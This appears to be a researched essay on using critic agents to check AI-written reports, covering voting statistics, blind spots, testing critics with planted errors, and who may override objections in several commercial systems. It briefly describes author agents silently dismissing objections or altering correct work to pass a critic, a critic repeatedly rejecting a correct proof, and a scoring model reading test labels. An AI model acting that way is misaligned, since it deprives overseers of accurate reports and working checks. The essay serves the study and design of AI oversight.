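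Watts and Sokol tested checkers on a maths problem that GPT-4o-mini usually solved at first. When a scripted user insisted on a wrong answer, the model's final answer was wrong 62 times out of 100. Checkers approved 73% of the correct answers and 21% of the wrong ones. With six checkers, the failure rate fell to 15.6% over 1,000 released answers, at 6.6 times the cost of a single answer. According to the paper, an answer needed four approvals to be released, but the measured approval rates imply a failure rate of 3.7% with four approvals and 15.5% with three, so the experiment probably required only three. In a second test, six checkers cut the share of replies that leaked a password from 22% to 3.2%.

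The proof assumes that the votes on a given answer are independent and that the answer with the highest approval rate is a good one. The first assumption is fairly safe when the checkers are separate sessions with the same prompt, since none of them sees another's vote. The second can fail when the checkers share blind spots, because a wrong answer that the checking model can't recognise as wrong may get more votes than a right one.

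Suppose 80% of an author agent's answers are good, and each checker approves 80% of good answers and 20% of ordinary bad ones. The last column adds a blind spot, where 2% of all answers are bad ones that each checker approves 95% of the time.

| Checkers | Approvals needed | Failure rate, no blind spot | Failure rate, with blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 3 | 1.5% | 3.9% |
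| 25 | 15 | about 1 in 300,000 | 2.5% |

Increasing the number of checkers from five to 25 almost eliminates failures in one column but barely reduces them in the other. A stricter threshold would make things worse because it would reject a larger share of the good answers than of the blind-spot ones.

AI reviewers can all make the same mistake. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), all five AI reviews of one function missed the same planted bug, complained about something else, and declared the function correct. Agarwal describes a case in which more than 80 agents, some assigned to attack the claim, unanimously agreed that a security flaw existed, but a single practical test showed that it didn't.

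The planning-model experiment gives a rough measure of how much of a checker's error is random. One run of DeepSeek-V4-flash flagged 20% of the correct models and missed 8.3% of the planted errors. If mistakes were independent across runs and equally likely on every item, a majority vote of five runs would flag 5.8% of the correct models and miss 0.5% of the planted errors. The actual vote flagged 11.7% and missed 6.8%. Voting therefore cut false alarms by about 40%, but most of the misses recurred across runs.

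Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee the second assumption. Their more careful estimate allows some wrong answers to be approved more often than others, and still extrapolates to one failure in a trillion at 109 times the cost of an unchecked answer. The estimate is based on 62 wrong answers to one maths problem. A sample of that size could easily miss a blind spot that accounts for up to about 5% of wrong answers, so the extrapolation isn't credible.

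Trying again also gives a bad answer more chances to pass. If the author agent reads the wrong column of a spreadsheet every time, every new draft will contain the error, and the system will eventually release one in which the critic misses it. A critic can also keep rejecting a correct answer. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), a critic rejected the solution to one mathematical problem at every stage, although human referees found it correct apart from minor revisions. A company would need to limit the number of attempts and have a person take over when the system reaches that limit.

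### Testing a critic before relying on it

A company can estimate *r* and *f* by running the critic on reports with known errors and on reports without any. To plant an error, someone changes one thing in a report that analysts have already verified, such as the years used to calculate a growth rate, or "after the emails" to "because of the emails". The contractors who worked on CriticGPT made their bugs harder to catch by checking that a critic missed each one in at least one of three tries.

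Planted errors differ from the ones an author agent makes, as McAleese and colleagues warn about their own test. Past errors are more natural but usually easier to catch, because somebody has already found them. It seems best to test with both and report the results separately. The company should also report results for each type of error, because an overall figure can hide large differences. In *Opt-Verifier* (2026), one checker caught 89% of the errors in a planning model's goal but only 67% of those in its constraints.

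Labels can reveal which claims were planted for a test. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) used fake claims to test a model that scored code reviews, then found that the model could read their labels, "SEED-A" to "SEED-D". A file named "churn_report_with_error" would create the same problem.

Running the critic on reports known to be correct measures its false-alarm rate, but a reliable estimate takes many reports. If a critic raises no flags on 50 correct claims, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 6%. At that rate, if 2% of claims are wrong and the critic catches 60% of them, only about one flag in six would be right. Claims from the same report tend to share data and mistakes, so 100 claims from five reports provide less evidence than 100 from different reports. *We Fixed the Scorer First* reports in its title that a correction for this kind of clustering "killed" its own result.

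Someone should also review every flag on a claim labelled correct before counting it as a false alarm. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a checker for mathematical statements translated into computer-readable form. Its numerical check flagged 41 statements labelled "correct" in the test set, and all 41 had real defects.

To learn whether the critic does better than an analyst, the company can have an analyst review some of the same reports. Someone else then judges both sets of objections without knowing their source. The judge should record whether each objection names the planted error and whether it is true, because a judge asked only which review seems better would favor fluent writing.

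Once the critic is in use, the company can record every objection, the decision on it, the reason for the decision, and what later turned out to be true. The decision alone doesn't show whether an objection was right, because it may have been wrongly accepted or overruled. *The Verification Stack* (OpenHands, 2026) counts a review bot's suggestion as correct if it ends up in the finished code. By that measure, a bot scores well even if programmers accept useless changes from it, and an error that nobody notices never counts as a miss.

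Someone therefore needs to audit the record occasionally by checking it against the data. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports that errors got past all the critics in 7.9% of 522 work sessions, but it gives no false-alarm rate because nobody had established which drafts were correct before the critics asked for changes. An audit should cover a random sample of accepted objections, overruled objections, and claims that passed without objection. The last group takes the most work because errors there are rare. In the first example above, an auditor would find about five errors in 100 passed claims, or only about one if the system used the better author agent.

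## From objection to decision in a company

An objection affects a decision only if somebody has to deal with it. A log may show that a critic is usually right, but the critic's objections don't help if the author agent can ignore them and send the report anyway. A company therefore has to decide who answers an objection, who may dismiss it, and who may release the report while the objection is unresolved.

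### Four outcomes and who controls them

A decision right is the authority to make a particular choice on the company's behalf. Suppose the critic objects that a price cut began in the same month as the welcome emails. The objection can then lead to four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens to the churn report | Who decides | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic revision | The author agent rewrites the sentence about the emails, or leaves it | The author agent | It rejects a sound objection or spoils a correct claim |
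| Block | The harness holds the report back until the critic approves it | The critic, under rules that a person wrote | A false alarm stops correct work |
| Escalation | An analyst or manager receives the claim and the objection | That person | People run short of time and approve everything |
| Recorded dissent | The report goes out with the objection attached | Each reader | Readers skip the objection |

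A critic has little effect if the author agent is allowed to dismiss its findings. The author agent wrote the claim and still has its own arguments in context when it reads the objection. If it rejects the objection without telling anyone, the manager never learns about it. The two-person rule for payments would offer no protection if the maker could overrule the checker in the same way.

With an unlimited veto, the author agent may change a correct claim just to get the report approved. A block should therefore become an escalation after a fixed number of attempts.

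### Revision before anyone sees the objection

Google added a critic to its coding agent Jules in 2025. The critic reviews a finished change in a single pass, flags problems without fixing them, and returns the change to Jules. The critic can review each revision until it has nothing left to flag, and the user then receives the code. Google describes no way for the user to see objections that Jules rejected. It reports no measured results and still advises users to review the code carefully.

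A design for insurance adds a person at the end. Underwriters decide whether to insure a business and on what terms. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, built an assistant that can recommend a decision but can't make one. It works in five steps:

1. The system collects the application, inspection reports, financial statements and the insurer's guidelines.
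2. The author agent assesses the risk and drafts a recommendation.
3. The critic reads the draft and the reasoning behind it, compares every stated fact with the files, and lists errors, unsupported assumptions and breaches of the guidelines.
4. The author agent revises the draft once.
5. The underwriter reads the revised recommendation with its sources, and accepts, changes or overrides it.

The agents' tools can only read data, and the output format has no field for an action that would bind the insurer. But the critic has little independence from the author agent, because it reads that agent's reasoning and both run on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

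Roy and Singh tested the design on 500 cases that experts had already decided:

| Measure | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that match the experts' decision | 92% | 96% |
| The same, for 100 simple cases | 98% | 99% |
| The same, for 150 complex cases | 85% | 93% |
| Cases with unsupported claims | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Bad risks wrongly recommended for cover | 18 | 5 |
| Median processing time | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
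| Model cost per case | $0.29 | $0.55 |

In one case, a restaurant declared that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed cocktails. The author agent recommended standard cover. The critic flagged the contradiction, and the revised recommendation made cover depend on an explanation.

About 88% of the critic's flags were right, and 78% of all flags led the author agent to make a revision. So even if the author agent rejected every false alarm, at least 10% of all flags were right but led to no revision, or about one correct flag in nine. The output format has a field for flags, but Roy and Singh don't say whether the underwriter sees the objections that the author agent rejected. The underwriter can also question the recommendation in a chat, which brings back the problem from the consultant study just before the binding decision.

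The system's own designers ran this test offline on curated cases, and they call the results an upper bound. They did not compare the critic with an author agent that was just told to recheck its work, although in an earlier experiment coding agents improved after a false message that their work was incomplete. The accuracy figures cover only the recommendations. Roy and Singh list the underwriters' override rate as a measure but don't report it, so we don't know whether the critic improved any human decisions.

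The Researcher agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot lets the reviewing model rewrite the report. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes a Critique mode in which GPT writes a report and Claude checks and improves it before delivery. GPT can't dismiss Claude's corrections, and the two models come from different developers. But nobody checks Claude's changes, and the user receives a single finished report that doesn't show where the models disagreed.

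*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's own blog, reports that Researcher with Critique gained 7.0 points on a benchmark of 100 research tasks. It also reports a 13.88% lead over Perplexity Deep Research, another company's product and the best system in the benchmark's original paper. Microsoft's chart has no score for Researcher without Critique, so the gain could come from the first model, the search tools or the review.

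### Critics that can stop the work

Isotopes AI gives critic agents a veto in its system for analysing financial data, which has more than 50 specialised agents and is the subject of *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*. A planner first writes a plan with criteria for acceptable work, and the user has to approve it. Other agents then write and run the code, but the agent that wrote it can't declare it finished. Critics that run on models from other providers judge the output against the criteria.

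A veto sends the work back to the same team for another attempt. The work goes to the user if critics keep rejecting it or contradict each other, or if an agent breaks a company policy. This order seems sensible because the agents fix routine faults, such as a missing invoice number, and leave disputes they can't settle to a person.

Isotopes AI's figures cover 522 sessions with real users. The work passed at the first attempt in 130 of them. In 351, critics rejected at least one version before the work passed. In the other 41, all the critics approved the result but the user rejected it. The company counts the first two groups as successes, a rate of 92.1%, but these include any sessions with errors that the user didn't notice. The final critic caught only seven of the 48 faulty sessions known to have reached it.

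The vetoes also used a lot of computing. In the sessions that needed extra attempts, those attempts used 38.6% of the computing credits, mostly in 109 sessions with six or more extra rounds. The company argues that mistaken vetoes correct themselves because later versions move towards approval. That isn't very reassuring, since a mistaken veto also ends once the author agent has changed correct work enough to satisfy the critic.

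In a trial, the system found the right discrepancy between invoices and expenses in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for a single agent. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a system in which up to seven specialised agents review each merge request, a programmer's proposal to change the company's code. A coordinator agent, usually running on a stronger model, removes duplicates and drops findings that it considers speculative or wrong. It then applies a fixed rule. Minor suggestions don't prevent approval, several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk cancel it, and one critical finding blocks the merge, although people can override the block.

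The programmer can reply "won't fix", and the coordinator treats the finding as resolved. If the programmer replies "I disagree" and gives reasons, the coordinator either accepts them or argues back. A human reviewer can also write "break glass", which forces an approval whatever the agents found.

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system reviewed 48,095 merge requests, and people used "break glass" on 288 of them, or 0.6%. This figure, the one Cloudflare is proudest of, is weak evidence that the findings were right. The agents reported about 7,400 critical findings in that month, though some were probably repeats, because the average merge request went through 2.7 reviews. Even so, programmers must have cleared most of the blocks by fixing the code or replying "won't fix". Cloudflare doesn't say how often they did each, how many findings were correct, or how many faults the agents missed.

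Its way of matching the review to the risk would work for business reports too. A change of up to ten lines usually gets two agents and costs 20 cents on average to review. A change of 11 to 100 lines usually gets four agents and costs 67 cents. Changes of more than 100 lines, and any that touch security-sensitive files, get at least seven agents and cost $1.68. A company could sort its reports by the money at stake instead.

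### Keeping the disagreement in view

In December 2025, Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* introduced a system in which the critic's disagreement can reach the final report. Its agents investigate alerts about possible attacks. A director agent asks questions, and four expert agents search their own data sources for answers. The critic inspects the evidence behind each finding and scores its credibility. The director then decides whether to continue or to write the report.

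One alert turned out to come from routine monitoring, but while reviewing an expert's work, the critic noticed that a related process had exposed a credential, such as a password, in its command line. The expert had judged the credential handling secure. The director redirected the investigation, and the report to staff included both the exposed credential and the contradiction between expert and critic, so that staff could fix the exposure and look into why the expert had missed it.

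The critic also has a less visible influence on the director, who relies on a timeline that the critic builds from the findings it considers credible. If the critic scores a sound finding too low, that finding may drop out of the investigation. In Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications*, from April 2026, the critic scored about 26% of 170,000 findings below the level for "plausible". These scores are the critic's own judgments, so the 26% doesn't measure how often the experts were wrong.

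Slack acknowledges that the critic could create a false sense of assurance. It uses a stronger model for the critic than for the experts, and tells the critic to judge only the findings in front of it. Slack also expects invented findings to stand out in the timeline because they won't fit the rest of the evidence. But a consistent story can be wrong, and this step might remove a true finding that contradicts it.

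Microsoft uses a simpler method to keep disagreement visible. In Researcher's Model Council mode, GPT and Claude research the same question separately, and the user receives both full reports with a summary that compares them. Neither model's answer can change the other's. The user has more to read, though, and may put too much weight on agreement between two models with correlated errors.

The table compares who can set an objection aside in each system. None of the results comes from an independent test.

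| System | Who can set an objection aside | What the person receives | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jules | Google doesn't say | Revised code | No measurements |
| Underwriting assistant | The author agent, then the underwriter | A revised recommendation with sources | Designers' offline test on 500 curated cases |
| Researcher, Critique mode | The reviewing model, which edits the draft itself | One finished report | Microsoft's own benchmark result |
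| Team of Rivals | Nobody below the user | Approved output | Company figures from 522 real sessions |
| Cloudflare's code review | The coordinator, the programmer or a human reviewer | Merged findings and a verdict | Company usage figures for one month |
| Slack's investigations | The director agent | A report that can include the disagreement | One example and the critic's own scores |
| Researcher, Model Council mode | The user | Both reports and a comparison | No measurements |

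### What objections do to the people who read them

An objection may help a manager tell right claims from wrong ones. It may also just make the manager more suspicious of everything, or lead the manager to trust the critic as blindly as the author agent before it. Suppose a manager rules on 100 claims, of which 80 are correct. The critic objects to 12 of the 20 wrong claims and to 8 of the correct ones. The numbers are invented, but they show how the three reactions differ:

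| Manager's reaction | Correct claims accepted | Wrong claims rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Trusts every claim less | 64 | 9 | 73 |
| Always follows the critic | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| Weighs each objection | 77 | 12 | 89 |

Here, a manager who always follows the critic does better than one with no critic, but contributes nothing and would do badly with a worse critic. The last two rows differ only on correct claims that the critic disputes. The manager who always follows the critic drops all eight, while the one who weighs the objections drops three.

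*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports a result similar to the second row of the table. In the experiments, people made decisions with a recommendation from an AI model. When a second opinion always appeared beside the recommendation, they followed the model less often when it was wrong, but also when it was right. This happened whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI model. When people could choose whether to ask for another person's opinion, they sometimes followed the model less often when it was wrong without also following it less often when it was right. This supports letting managers request objections, although a manager in persuasive lock-in is unlikely to request one.

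Results for machine devil's advocates are a little more encouraging. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, also from 2024, Chiang and colleagues tested several, some arguing against an AI model's recommendation and others against the group's majority view. They found some evidence that arguing against the AI's recommendation helped groups rely on the AI when they should, without much extra effort. Nemeth's assigned objectors had mostly hardened people's views, but they attacked the listeners' own opinions. People may be more open to objections to a machine's opinion.

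An objection can also be as short as a highlighted phrase. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (Gosline and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment at Accenture, a consulting firm, in which employees worked with text from a language model. Those who saw highlights on likely errors and omissions caught more of them than those who saw plain text. A highlight shows people where to look without arguing for a conclusion, so it may leave more of the judgement to them. The models of that time made different errors from today's, and a real critic would also highlight some correct sentences.

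People don't always accept a critic's objections. When CriticGPT objected to answers that a first reviewer had called flawless, second reviewers saw a serious problem in only about a quarter of them. Those reviewers' job was to judge answers carefully, and a manager with ten minutes before a meeting may not have time to do the same.

These experiments don't test the situation that matters most here, in which a manager has a persuasive report, an objection from a separate critic, and a business question with no known answer. A company can test how its own managers react by adding a few objections it knows are wrong and correcting them before anyone acts. If managers accept nearly all of these objections, they have shifted their reliance from the report to the critic.

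### What the manager should see first

The order of the material matters because the first answer people see can influence how they read the rest. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways to make people think before they accept an AI recommendation, such as requiring them to make their own decision before seeing it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than simple explanations did, but people gave the most effective designs the worst ratings.

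For the churn report, the manager could work through the material in this order:

1. The manager looks at the churn figures and a calendar of recent campaigns and price changes, then writes down the most likely cause of the fall.
2. The manager reads the author agent's claim in one sentence, "Churn fell from 5% to 4% because of our new welcome emails", without the reasons for it.
3. The manager reads the critic's objection that a price cut began in the same month.
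4. The manager opens the evidence on both sides, such as the price list and any comparison with customers who received no emails.
5. The manager accepts the claim, rejects it or marks it "cannot confirm", and gives a reason.

The first step gives the manager an independent answer to compare with both agents' answers. It only helps if the manager knows enough to form one, so an analyst should take this step for a technical claim. It also takes time, and the underwriters in Roy and Singh's design spent five to ten minutes on a whole case, which leaves little room for an independent judgement. A company would have to reserve the full procedure for claims that could change an expensive decision.

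Showing the objection before the author agent's evidence may favour the critic. A company could reverse the order for half of its managers and compare their decisions. If the order makes a large difference, the managers are responding to the presentation more than to the evidence.

If the evidence doesn't settle the dispute, the report should include the uncertainty beside the claim: "A price cut began in the same month, and we can't separate its effect from that of the emails." That sentence has to stay with the claim when someone copies the claim into a slide or asks a model to summarize the report. Otherwise, the board will read that the emails cut churn and won't see the objection, which will appear only in the log.

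### Effective challenge

In 2011, two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), told banks to subject their mathematical models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who could get the models changed. They said it depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The new guidance mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that it explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued it jointly with the Federal Reserve and the OCC. The FDIC's release, quoted in regreport.info's *Banking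 regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026), states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards.

According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026), supervisors can still criticise a bank if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices, and they plan to request information about AI models, including agents. For now, a bank can't cite either document as a rule for its checking agents. The three conditions are still a useful test for any company, but most have to apply to the people around the agent.

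Human reviewers have good incentives when they are independent enough of the model's developers and their pay doesn't depend on approval. An agent's behaviour depends on the incentives of the people who choose its model, instructions and thresholds. If one team runs both agents and has a target for reports per week, it will be tempted to make the critic flag less. Cloudflare openly sets its reviewers to lean towards approval. That may be right for its code, but someone outside the team that wants the approvals should make that choice. A company could give its risk or audit department control of the critic's settings.

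Competence means the critic can find the errors that matter in the company's work. The underwriting critic did well on average but failed to recognise that a daycare centre on the premises triggered a special rule. Tests with known errors can reveal such gaps, and the company should repeat them whenever it changes either model. The person who rules on escalated objections also needs competence, because a manager who can't read a churn calculation will probably side with the better-written argument.

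Influence is the hardest condition for an agent to meet. A human reviewer who is ignored can complain to a senior manager, but a critic agent can only do what the harness allows. The harness should therefore deliver objections directly to the decision-maker, so that the author agent can't leave any out. Only a named person should be able to dismiss a serious objection, and they should have to give a written reason. Senior managers also have to support a decision to hold a report back, even when it is due that afternoon.

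By these standards, the underwriting critic has little influence, because its findings go to the author agent first. The Isotopes AI critics have plenty of influence, but nobody knows how often they reject correct work, so their competence is uncertain. A company with its own critic could start by counting the reports that changed in the last three months because of an objection. If there were none, the author agent may be excellent, or everyone may be ignoring the critic. The company could find out which by planting a few errors in copies of old reports and tracking what happens to the objections.
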